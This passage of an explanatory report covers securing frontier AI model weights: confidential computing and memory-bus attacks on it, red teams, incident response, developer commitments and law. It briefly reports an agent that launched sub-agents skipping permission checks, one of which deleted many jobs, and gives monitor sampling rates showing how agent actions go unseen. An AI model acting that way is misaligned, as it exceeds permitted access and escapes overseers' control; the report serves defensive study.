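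*AI Security Priorities* reports that two large projects were under way in July 2026, one by Microsoft and OpenAI on Microsoft's Azure cloud and one by Amazon and Anthropic on Amazon's cloud. But it warns of a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems. Companies still have to manage keys for large numbers of machines, fit attestation into frequent software updates, and investigate incidents without looking inside the TEE. They also lack a common format for attestations from different makers' chips.

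Other parts of the technology are already on sale. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer confidential computing on their clouds. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that its own staff cannot read customers' data, and an outside security company has examined that claim. Cohere offers a service that hides prompts and responses from whoever runs the infrastructure. Cohere's documentation describes this as protection for customers' data, so the service is weaker evidence that companies can protect frontier weights the same way. VentureBeat cited a survey in which 18% of organisations used confidential computing in production and 57% were testing it, but those figures cover all uses of the technology.

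*private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives one person's forecast of about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services built on confidential computing by mid-2027. It argues that such services would protect both users' prompts and the weights, so a thief would have to break the same defences to reach either.

A developer that is ready to switch to confidential computing may not be able to do so everywhere at once if some of its accelerators don't support it. Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs, across three cloud companies. TPUs did not yet support confidential computing, according to the newsletter writer elsiejang1 in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. If the hypothetical developer protected the weights at two of its serving sites but used unprotected chips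 at the third, a dishonest cloud employee there could still read them from memory. The developer would have to keep its most capable model off those chips, even if that meant serving fewer customers.

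## What confidential computing leaves exposed

On accelerators that support it, confidential computing hides the weights from the people who run a machine. Someone who decides which programs receive the decryption key, or who can open the server's case, may still be able to get them.

### People who can approve a program

An engineer who can sign a harmful program or an administrator who can change the rule for releasing the decryption key has nearly as much power as someone who can read the weight file. Confidential computing therefore still leaves a risk from insiders, but from a much smaller group of them.

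Suppose five engineers at the invented developer can sign serving programs, and five members of its security team can edit the list of programs that may receive the key. If the key service accepts any program that is either signed or listed, an attacker needs to hijack only one of the ten accounts. If each account has a 1% chance of being hijacked, the attacker has a 9.6% chance of success (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If a program must be both signed and listed, the attacker needs one account from each group, and the chance falls to about 0.24%, or (1 − 0.99⁵)². The chance was 87% when 200 people could read the weights.

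This calculation assumes that a person signs each program. A company may instead let a build account sign programs automatically once they pass its tests, and whoever controls that account can get anything signed. A safer design keeps the signing key in a hardware module that uses it only after two people approve the finished file.

Thiergart and colleagues also want developers to check attestations continuously and record the results in a log that reveals any tampering. If each new program had to appear in such a log a day before the key service would accept it, other employees would have time to ask what it was for. Without the delay, they might discover a theft only after the weights were gone.

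The chip maker has even more power. It signs the firmware, the built-in software that isolates an accelerator's memory and produces its attestations. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify this firmware can switch those protections off, and one who can modify the chip during manufacturing can bypass all of them. A developer can't vet the chip maker's staff, but under the SL5 draft the developer would test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. The tests would check that the rest of the machine can't read protected memory, that attestations are valid, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. They should catch a feature that doesn't work, but probably not a back door designed to stay hidden.

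### Attacks on the memory bus

In autumn 2025, researchers published three cheap attacks on processors that support confidential computing. In each, someone places a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot. The board can monitor or alter the data that passes through.

| Attack | Equipment cost | What the device does | Products affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
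| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Redirects memory addresses, which exposes protected memory | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory |
| WireTap | Up to about $1,000 | Reads encrypted traffic | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Reads encrypted traffic on newer DDR5 memory | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and, indirectly, NVIDIA's confidential computing |

SGX is an older Intel technology that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. The costs come from KU Leuven (whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM), Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) and the TEE.fail team. According to The Hacker News (2025), the Battering RAM device behaves normally until a switch is flipped, then turns malicious. It also bypasses the software fixes that Intel and AMD introduced after an earlier attack by the same team.

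*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes building the device from second-hand equipment with tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier research had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

WireTap and TEE.fail work because server processors encrypt memory in a repeatable way:

encrypted block = *E*(key, address, data)

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted block is the same both times. An observer can't decrypt the block, but can learn what certain values look like when encrypted and recognise them later. Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers didn't have this weakness. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel removed this protection from the server version to increase the amount of memory it could encrypt from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

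In their most serious result, Chuang and colleagues recovered the secret used to certify an Intel processor's attestations, even though Intel's checks rated the machine as fully up to date. They could then produce valid attestations for programs running without protection. The attack takes about 15 minutes, according to a post on an Ethereum research forum, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The team also passed NVIDIA's check by presenting an attestation from an accelerator in a different computer.

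For model weights, forged attestations are probably a bigger danger than the few blocks of memory an observer might read. A thief could buy a server, recover its secret at home, and use it to forge an attestation telling the developer's key service that an approved program was running there. If the key service had no other check, it would release the key. The thief would also need the encrypted weight file, which might come from a hijacked storage account, but wouldn't have to touch any of the developer's machines.

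*CloakLM* notes that the accelerator's own memory holds the weights unencrypted even in confidential mode, so anyone who tapped it could read them. Tapping it should be much harder, though, because this memory is in the same package as the chip and has no slot for an interposer.

### The chip makers' answer

Intel and AMD both say their products were never meant to stop these attacks. In its response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said it would not issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw, because it had described this limit in 2021. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. A software update wouldn't be enough, since Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change how existing processors encrypt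 memory.

Some newer Intel processors have a stronger mode that stores a check value with each block of memory. Intel says this mode gives additional protection against attacks that redirect data, such as Battering RAM. It is much less useful against an observer who only reads the encrypted memory. Intel's technical paper on memory protection (2026) rates secrecy against physical attackers as "partial" with or without the check values, because the encryption is secure only if the attacker sees the encrypted data no more than once. Programmers can have their software add random values to sensitive data each time it is written to memory, but this takes extra storage.

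The chip makers' position is consistent, but it leaves out some of the people a developer worries about. Confidential computing can stop a cloud administrator who controls a machine remotely, but it may not stop a technician who replaces faulty memory modules. The security of the building still matters, because someone who can get inside can easily afford the $1,000 of equipment needed for an attack. The hypothetical developer could ask its cloud company to keep the servers in locked cages, require two people to be present whenever one is opened, and inspect the memory slots before the server is used again.

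Current products therefore do not meet RAND's SL4 condition that a TEE protect against physical attacks. The SL5 draft would require tamper protection around every part of an accelerator that holds unencrypted data. The chip might erase that data when it detects an intrusion.

### Checking where a machine is

An ordinary attestation shows what a machine is running but not who has custody of it. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes adding this information using each processor's unique identifier. The organisation that runs a data centre signs a certificate for each of its processors. When a machine requests the weights, the key service checks its attestation as usual, then checks that the organisation has signed a certificate for that processor.

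A thief's own server would fail the second check, even if the thief had extracted the secret from its processor, because the chip maker's certificate ties that secret to one identifier. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate when it sells a server, without waiting for the chip maker. In Sakurai's prototype, the second check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel processors.

Other schemes do something similar. AMD lets registered cloud companies mark attestations as coming from their machines, and Intel lets owners vouch for theirs, but each scheme covers only its maker's processors. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of organisations that keeps a shared register of machines and their locations, covers processors from more than one maker. Adding a machine requires a majority vote and costly evidence, such as an in-person inspection by members. A design called Data Center Execution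 Assurance relies on a separate security chip, or a software version of one, and takes roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds. Sakurai presents that delay as a disadvantage, but it would hardly matter for a serving machine that fetches its key once and runs for days. The stronger argument for *TEE Anchor* is that it works on Intel, AMD and Arm processors and doesn't depend on another chip, which could have flaws of its own.

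The scheme doesn't protect against someone with physical access to the organisation's own machines. Sakurai leaves that threat to the organisation's guards and purchasing checks. The scheme also gives employees who can issue certificates the power to approve machines. One of them could approve a server outside the organisation's premises, so issuing a certificate should require two people, like any other change to the key-release rule.

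### An attack that needs no physical access

The chip makers' answer doesn't cover attacks that work entirely through software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes one on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP. The attacker needs full control of the host machine and the ability to rewrite its start-up firmware, which an administrator can often do remotely. AMD designed SEV-SNP to withstand this kind of attacker.

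AMD tries to make old firmware harmless by giving each firmware version its own attestation key. The processor starts with a root secret and hashes it repeatedly, with fewer repetitions for newer versions. Hashing can't be reversed, so someone who breaks into an old version shouldn't be able to work out the key for a newer one. Shen and Qin used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the chip's security processor. They then recovered the root secret, which let them forge an attestation for any version, including the latest.

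AMD replied in April 2026 that no action was necessary, because the attack relies on the earlier flaw. But that flaw is in permanent code on the chip that AMD can't update, and Shen and Qin have now defeated the system of version keys that AMD used to protect against it. A developer's best response is probably to stop releasing keys to EPYC Milan machines. Certificates like Sakurai's would not be enough, because a cloud administrator could carry out the attack on a processor that the company had already vouched for.

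Shen and Qin demonstrated their attack only on Milan, so their work doesn't show that newer AMD processors have the same weakness. Researchers have found other software attacks on SEV-SNP, and AMD has fixed several through updates. A key service can require those updates before it releases a key, as long as the processor's reported version can't be faked.

Attestation also depends on digital signatures. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in widely used cryptography but did not name the affected algorithms, so outsiders can't yet tell whether any chip's attestations are affected.

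### Accelerators that depend on the processor

TEE.fail tapped only the processor's memory, but it also undermined NVIDIA's protection because the accelerator relies on the processor's TEE. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on that TEE for both memory isolation and code verification. If the processor's TEE fails, the accelerator cannot protect the weights on its own.

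The SL5 draft would make each accelerator responsible for its own security. The chip would have an identity built in during manufacturing and a key store that the rest of the machine can't read. Data would arrive encrypted from its origin, and the accelerator would handle it in a fixed order:

1. It blocks the processor's access to the memory it is about to use.
2. It decrypts the data there and does the calculation.
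3. It encrypts the result.
4. Only then does it let the processor read that memory again.

An attacker who controlled the processor would then see only encrypted data. The draft also requires that the links between accelerators be encrypted and that the accelerators run only signed code. The signing requirement covers both the firmware and the small programs that perform single operations, such as multiplying two blocks of numbers.

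Signing each operation separately does not protect the weights if an attacker can choose the order in which operations run. Suppose the approved operations include one that copies a block of numbers and another that writes a block to the outgoing area of memory, both of which a serving program needs. An attacker who controls the processor could copy the weights with the first and send them out with the second, and every signature would be valid. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack.

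They point to Ascend-CC, a research design that Dhar and colleagues published in 2024, as one promising answer. In Ascend-CC, the accelerator controls access to its own memory without relying on the processor, and its firmware checks that tasks run in an approved sequence. In the example above, it would block the copying of the weights to the outgoing area because no approved sequence includes that step. An attack like TEE.fail on the processor's memory should also achieve much less, because the accelerator doesn't need the processor's attestation. The design still relies on the accelerator's maker, whose firmware does all the checking.

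The draft's other suggestion is to allow only larger blocks of verified code, called fused kernels. This doesn't require the chip maker's cooperation, but the developer itself has to merge and check the code, which could be complicated.

Chip makers need years to add hardware features, so Thiergart and colleagues advise developers to approach them while new chips are still in design. They consider it unresolved whether suitable accelerators will be available in time for SL5 and whether these checks are practical for real workloads.

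### Training and research

Research code changes much more often than a serving program. If 50 researchers at the hypothetical developer each ran four new versions a day for 250 days a year, they would produce 50,000 versions, compared with 52 for the serving program. If two people each spent ten minutes reviewing every version, they would need about 16,700 hours a year, the full-time work of roughly nine people.

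The developer could instead attest an outer program that rarely changes. It would hold the weights inside the TEE, run whatever code a researcher submitted, and limit how much output came back. Reviewers could then examine the outer program thoroughly without reviewing the researcher's code. This keeps cloud staff from reading the weights in memory, but a TEE can't distinguish an interpretability researcher examining one layer from a thief copying it. Protection against the researcher comes from the output limit, which a developer could also set without a TEE. A flaw that let submitted code break out of the outer program would expose all the weights.

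Training is harder to protect because of its scale. *CloakLM* notes that the protection has to cover every machine and accelerator used, so a single one without a TEE breaks it. *AI Security Priorities* recommends work on confidential fine-tuning and on secure designs for the main training run, whose intermediate checkpoints can represent months of computing. For now, the developer would have to protect its training cluster mostly with older methods, such as restricted read access, tight limits on outgoing data and close monitoring.

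### Debugging, incidents and lost keys

A TEE hides an intruder's code as well as the developer's. If an intruder takes over the serving program through a flaw, their code runs in memory that the cloud company's security tools can't read. Restarting the machine may remove the intruder, but it also erases the evidence.

Investigators can still watch what crosses the TEE's boundary, including requests for keys at odd times, connections to unfamiliar addresses and unusual amounts of outgoing data. *AI Security Priorities* suggests signed error reports and other narrowly limited records for faults inside dedicated weight hardware, and the same idea would work in a TEE. A report might contain only an error code, the program's version and the amount of memory in use.

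The developer could also build an inspection tool into the TEE and lock it until two custodians activate it. The developer would have to include the tool before any incident, because adding it later means loading a different program and losing the evidence. The tool would be useful only occasionally, but its ability to read the weights would be a permanent risk. That risk seems reasonable on one isolated test machine but not across the whole service.

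A TEE can also lock a developer out of its own keys. Some TEEs tie a stored key to the exact software and firmware running when they saved it. *AI Security Priorities* warns that firmware updates can change the measurements that attestation depends on, so a routine update could leave a machine unable to recover its own key. If the invented developer updated all three serving sites on the same night, it could lose three of its six copies at once. It should update one site at a time and confirm that each can still load the weights before updating the next.

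A backup key split among several custodians would reduce this danger, but RAND's SL4 rules it out by requiring that the key exist only inside the TEE. A developer at a lower security level should probably keep a backup key, since an accident seems more likely than a conspiracy among the custodians.

### Secure weight modules

Most of these problems arise because a TEE is a protected area inside a general-purpose computer. A secure weight module would be a separate device, built only to store a model's weights and run the model. RAND's sealed devices for SL5 follow the same idea. *AI Security Priorities* ranks the secure weight module eighth in importance, four places below confidential computing.

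The module would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers, and no general-purpose instructions that an attacker could use to copy data. Its memory would have two parts, one for the weights and one for inputs, intermediate results and answers. The weights could reach the calculating circuits only along fixed paths, and the module would have no instruction for sending them out. A separate monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything but run the model. According to *AI Security Priorities*, even the best TEE systems rely on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. A much simpler device might let engineers prove mathematically that certain leaks are impossible.

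Nobody has yet built a complete module. *AI Security Priorities* suggests a target of less than 10% performance loss. The module must withstand state-backed attackers who can hold it, cut it open and measure its power use, a stricter requirement than the usual standard for tamper-resistant hardware. Leading firms estimate that the tamper resistance alone would take 18 months to four years to develop, and the whole device is probably several years from production.

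A module built only to run models would do little for training or interpretability research. It would also send out answers, which a rival could use to train another model to imitate them. This is called distillation. To hinder it, the module could return less detail with each answer, add small random changes, and flag suspicious patterns of questions. *AI Security Priorities* treats distillation as an unsolved problem for many uses.

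### Scrambling the layout in software

*CloakLM* takes nearly the opposite approach and needs no new hardware. Serving software usually loads a model into accelerator memory in large, continuous blocks and reads them in the same order for every token. Someone who captures that memory can use the regular pattern to work out where each layer begins and reassemble the model. *CloakLM* removes the pattern by shuffling the weights within and between layers and scattering them across the accelerator's physical memory. It also shapes the traffic between processor and accelerator to leave less spare capacity for copying data out. The serving program has a map of the true layout, so it works as usual.

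In tests with Llama and Qwen models, *CloakLM* ran at nearly normal speed. The paper puts the delay from confidential computing at about 10 to 20%. That is higher than most of the slowdowns Asad and Grunseid measured on well-tuned systems, though below their worst result, so CloakLM's speed advantage over confidential computing may be small.

*CloakLM* is designed to defend against another customer's machine in the same data centre, a neighbouring accelerator on the same network, and someone who taps the hardware. It assumes that these attackers can capture raw data but not the map that records the order of the weights. It doesn't defend against anyone who controls the operating system or hypervisor of the serving machine, such as a cloud administrator, because that person can read the map. The paper describes its aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy". A thief who captures all the memory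 has every weight and lacks only their order.

| | Confidential computing | Secure weight module | *CloakLM* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Isolated area in a general-purpose processor or accelerator | Dedicated device that can only run the model | Shuffled weights in ordinary accelerator memory |
| Stage | On sale | Proposal | Working research software |
| Loss of speed | From about 1% to over a third, depending on setup | Target under 10%; not measured | Small in the paper's own tests |
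| Attacker it should stop | Someone who controls the machine's software | A state-backed attacker who holds the device | Someone who captures raw data but can't read the map |
| Main gap | People who approve code; physical attacks | Distillation; no support for training | Anyone who controls the serving machine |

The invented developer could combine confidential computing with *CloakLM*, because its shuffling would make a tap on the accelerator's unencrypted memory less useful. It could also use *CloakLM* alone on older NVIDIA accelerators that don't support confidential computing. It would have to adapt the software for other makers' chips, since *CloakLM* works through NVIDIA's CUDA system.

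## Testing the defences and holding developers to them

A defence can work when a developer installs it and later fail unnoticed. This happened to a different kind of safeguard at Anthropic, the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters didn't run on traffic from outside contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging of anything they would have flagged, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

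A developer has to attack its own defences regularly to avoid a similar failure in protecting its weights. Outsiders can't run such tests, so they depend on promises, laws and auditors.

### Authorised theft exercises

In an authorised exfiltration exercise, a developer tests its defences by staging a theft. The invented developer could create a 2-terabyte file of random numbers and give it the same encryption, permissions and labels as the real weights. A tester tries to move this dummy file to an outside machine the developer also controls. A senior executive approves the exercise in writing, and the staff who watch for alarms don't know about it. The developer records which control stopped the tester, how much data got out, and how long a person took to respond.

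If the tester succeeds, the developer knows that the route is open, but a failure is harder to interpret because another tester or another route might have succeeded. A security team that misses 26% of thefts would still have a 5% chance of catching ten exercises in a row (0.74¹⁰), so ten straight catches can't rule out a miss rate of about a quarter. By the same calculation, 30 straight catches lower that limit to about 10%, and getting it below 1% would take 299. These limits all assume that real thieves behave like the testers.

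### Red teams that start with an employee's access

A red team plays the attacker with the developer's permission. Many red teams start outside the network, so they test little of what an insider could do. To test defences against insiders, the developer gives the team the laptop and account that someone in a real role would have, such as a researcher with an output quota or an engineer who maintains the build system. The team then sees how close it can get to the weights.

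In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) published non-binding plans for such tests. Outside specialists would simulate insider threats and attacks through software suppliers, and staff would test the physical security of the offices. In a narrower test that Anthropic has disclosed, a member of the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has fixed some of them, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

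Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2026 that METR, SecureBio and Accenture now had "employee-like access" to its models. This lets them study the models much as staff do, but it isn't the same as permission to try to steal the weights, so it doesn't replace a red team.

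A red team can show that an attacker could reach the weights from one ordinary account, but not how staff would respond to a real bribe or threat, because no responsible team would threaten an employee's family. The team also has only weeks to work, whereas an intelligence service may have years. And because the developer chooses which account the team starts from, the test may leave out the administrator who could do the most damage.

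AI makes repeated tests affordable. The median run in AISI's December test cost $168, so a weekly run would cost about $8,700 a year. The developer would have to run the tests on an isolated replica of its network, since models have attacked real systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company similarly uses its models to look for weaknesses in the sandboxes that contain training and evaluation work.

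There is no agreed standard for a good red team. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked writing such a standard second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to AI companies. The paper discloses this conflict of interest, and the ranking came from the wider group of experts.

### Stray copies, permissions and decoys

To estimate how many forgotten copies of its weights a search misses, a developer can hide marked dummy files around its storage and ask a team that doesn't know their locations to search. If the team finds 16 of 20 dummy files, the search catches about 80% of such files. If it also finds four real stray copies, there were probably about five in total, with one still missing. Real copies may be harder to find than planted ones, particularly if someone has compressed or renamed them, so the estimate of five is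 likely to be too low.

A review of permissions can also miss people with indirect access to the weights. The list of people who may read the weights can be short and correct even though many others can, for example, edit the membership of a group that may read them. A useful review therefore traces every chain of permissions that ends at the weights, their keys or the rule that releases the keys. It can't show what people intend to do with their access.

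Decoys, by contrast, are left in place to catch someone doing something wrong. Anthropic's 2024 plans included fake model weights that would trigger an alarm if anyone opened them. Such an alarm is strong evidence of an intruder. If the invented developer placed three convincing decoys among its six real copies, an intruder who picked a file at random would have a one in three chance of opening a decoy. A researcher who works with the model every day knows which copies are real and would probably never touch a decoy. Months without an alarm are therefore only weak evidence that there is no intruder.

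### Signs that a defence is decaying

Single test results matter less than how they change.

| Measurement | Sign of decay |
| --- | --- |
| Time until a person responds to an exercise | It gets longer from one exercise to the next |
| Accounts with any route to the weights | The number grows between reviews |
| Copies that are not on the official list | A search finds any, especially on new systems |
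| Temporary exceptions to the rules | Some are past their end date |
| Harmless test alarms | Fewer arrive than the team sent |
| Share of systems that monitoring covers | It falls as the company adds computing clusters |

Test alarms would have caught the fault in Anthropic's filters. If a program sends each control a daily test request that the control should block, and checks that the block appears in the log, the team learns of a failure within a day. Without such a check, a fall in the number of alarms could mean either that attacks have stopped or that the alarm has stopped working.

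Monitoring coverage is a particular problem with AI agents. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one of the company's monitors reads 25% of the consequential actions taken by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools. If the monitor picks requests independently at the 0.2% rate and an agent makes 100 suspicious requests, there is an 82% chance that the monitor reads none of them.

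The same blog post describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The employee's AI use was neither logged nor monitored. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft through the same gap might have gone unnoticed.

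Even a large security effort can miss an area. In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide security drive. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set conditions that each team had to meet before returning. The company cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. It later admitted that the work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where several of the summer's incidents happened.

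### When someone may have stolen the weights

At first, the security team rarely knows whether it is looking at a theft or a fault, and a thief can keep copying data while the team investigates. Suppose data is leaving the hypothetical developer at 100 megabits per second, or 45 gigabytes an hour, and an alarm goes off after one hour. The thief needs another 3.4 hours to reach 200 gigabytes, the compressed size the developer should plan for. One person should therefore be able to cut the connection at once, even if the transfer turns out to be legitimate.

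The team then has to do several things, roughly in this order:

1. Suspend the account involved and every other account, key and AI agent that its owner could have created.
2. Save the logs and the contents of memory before restarting any machine.
3. Work out how much data left and which copy it came from.
4. Replace the keys and fix the route, in case the intruder comes back for the rest.
5. Tell the cloud companies and partners that hold other copies, as well as law enforcement and regulators.

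A thief who has only 45 gigabytes may not have a usable copy, but if the thief has the whole file, the developer can only limit the damage. It can look for the model online by comparing suspicious services' answers with its own model's, and ask hosting sites to remove published copies. If each partner's copy contains a different hidden mark, the mark could show which partner's copy a published file came from.

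The developer also has to treat its public service as more exposed to attack. Someone who holds the weights can search for prompts that defeat the model's safety training, without any filters or account limits, and then try them on the public version. The developer may need to strengthen its filters or replace the model sooner. If the model could help with biological or cyber attacks, governments need to know that an unguarded copy exists, even if disclosing this is embarrassing.

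An incident at Anthropic in April 2026, probably the one involving the Discord group, shows why breaches need to be detected quickly. Contractors at data-labelling suppliers obtained a key that let them use unreleased models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but by then the contractors had had access to Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. If they had copied the weights in that time, cancelling the key would not have stopped them from using the copy.

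Experts who took part in *AI Security Priorities* ranked response plans third for cost-effectiveness. Companies that share lessons from incidents could also warn each other about a thief who moves from one company to the next.

### What the leading developers have promised

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each publish a framework that calls for stronger security as models' capabilities become more dangerous. The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) lists the types of security controls that a highly capable model needs, such as narrow permissions and outside audits.

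| Developer | Attacker it names | Are sophisticated insiders covered? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Most non-state attackers, such as cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies | No, only unsophisticated ones |
| Google DeepMind | The attackers in RAND's levels: SL2 for models that help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, SL4 for models that automate it | Not at SL2; from SL3 up, by RAND's definitions |
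| OpenAI | No single class | The framework doesn't specify |

Google DeepMind's framework is the most demanding on paper, because SL3 covers insiders with significant access. But the levels are recommendations for the whole field, and the company says its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt them too. OpenAI's list is easier to satisfy, because a company can have every kind of control on it without knowing which attackers those controls would stop.

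Anthropic is the most explicit about which attackers its security program doesn't cover. Its February 2026 risk report lists ten controls for weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by a second employee and hourly logins for privileged accounts. The report excludes sophisticated insiders and states with new attack methods from the program's scope. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* repeats the exclusion and adds that no frontier developer can stop such attackers. Anthropic also redacted its caveats to six of the ten controls, so outsiders can't tell which six are weaker than described.

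### The dispute over ASL-3

In May 2025, Anthropic activated a set of protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Eight days earlier, it had changed a footnote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the document that defined them. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats the protections had to cover. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was behind them.

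Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as those who have continuing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition depends on access rather than skill. A researcher with no hacking experience would qualify if they could request an hour on such a system. The remaining "basic" insiders have neither kind of access, so they are the least able to steal the weights.

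Anthropic gave three reasons in the policy's list of changes. It expected the danger from chemical and biological weapons to come from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a prompt that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft. It thought the relatively few employees who could steal the model did not significantly affect the risk. And it thought the danger from a model capable of AI research came mainly from the model sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

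The first reason overlooks that an insider could publish the weights and give everyone an unguarded model. A developer can't recall downloaded copies the way it can block a jailbreak. The second may be right, but it depends on how many people have access and how trustworthy they are. If each of the 200 people who can read the weights at the hypothetical developer poses a 0.1% risk per year, the chance of at least one theft is 18% a year. The third is reasonable for models with the modest research abilities it addressed, but weaker for models that could do a rival's research.

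The change is still partly defensible, because it is better for a company to admit that it can't stop its most trusted engineers from stealing the weights than to keep a promise it can't meet. But the timing was poor. Anthropic narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it, which made it hard for outsiders to tell whether the company had carefully judged the risk or had done what was convenient.

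Anthropic's May 2025 policy lists "corporate espionage teams" among the attackers it promised to resist. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post, argues that this must include such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Those companies operate data centres where Claude runs, so their staff have physical access that an ordinary corporate spy lacks.

Whether Anthropic can keep its promise depends on whether a cloud company's employee counts as an "insider". If so, anyone there who can get access to the machines is a sophisticated insider, and the policy doesn't promise protection against them. If "insider" means only Anthropic's own staff, as most readers would assume, the promise covers a cloud company's spies, and Anthropic probably couldn't keep it. The policy's wording supports the critics' reading, since it lists "internal employees" and corporate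 espionage teams as separate groups. The practical risk may still be small, because a cloud company caught stealing from a customer would face criminal charges and lose the trust its business depends on. Anthropic's February 2026 definition still didn't specify whether an insider could work for another company.

### What Anthropic's latest policy requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ greatly on the security of weights.

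| If a model could | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace rare experts in designing new ones | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
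| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Ambitious security research; logs of all critical development work, with AI searching them for threats, including insiders | Roughly SL4, plus controls on malicious insiders with the highest access, up to the chief executive |

The last recommendation is much stricter than anything in the 2025 policy. Even the most privileged engineer, or the person who runs the company, shouldn't be able to turn the model to catastrophic use. But Anthropic says it can't commit to the recommendations in the right-hand column on its own. It promises to meet that standard, delaying development if necessary, only while it has a clear lead in highly capable AI. If all its competitors have strong protections, it promises to match those protections.

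The policy therefore doesn't require Anthropic to stop sophisticated insiders today. It requires a risk report every three to six months and, about once a year, an outside review of whether the company followed its own procedures, but not of whether they worked. Anthropic must also get an outside review of a risk report if it covers a model that automates AI research and its redactions hide something important, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one. A review that the trust requests can stay private. Since July, Anthropic has had to show the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, instead of nearly all staff. That reduces the number of people who could leak details of the defences, but also the number who could object to them.

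Anthropic removed the stronger commitments when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, earlier versions promised to pause if the company couldn't put the required safeguards in place. The newsletter writer thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic argues in the policy that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Both points can be true. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) now sets the company's security goals, including two "moonshot" research projects that began by April. Anthropic describes these as public goals, not hard commitments.

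### What the law requires

GovAI notes that frameworks like these became the basis for laws in Europe, California and New York. None of these laws sets a security level that developers must reach.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign it must define which attackers their security should stop, "including non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". They should also keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, review at least every six months who may access them, and run background checks on people who have or could reasonably get access. Signatories may use other measures that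 achieve the same aims.

The Code is the most specific of the three about insiders, though it lets each company decide how capable an insider to plan for. It exempts models weaker than one whose weights anyone can already download. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta refused. The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025. The European Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

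California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This covers insiders, but a developer can comply by describing even modest practices. The law matters mainly because developers must then follow what they published or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

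New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it close to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days.

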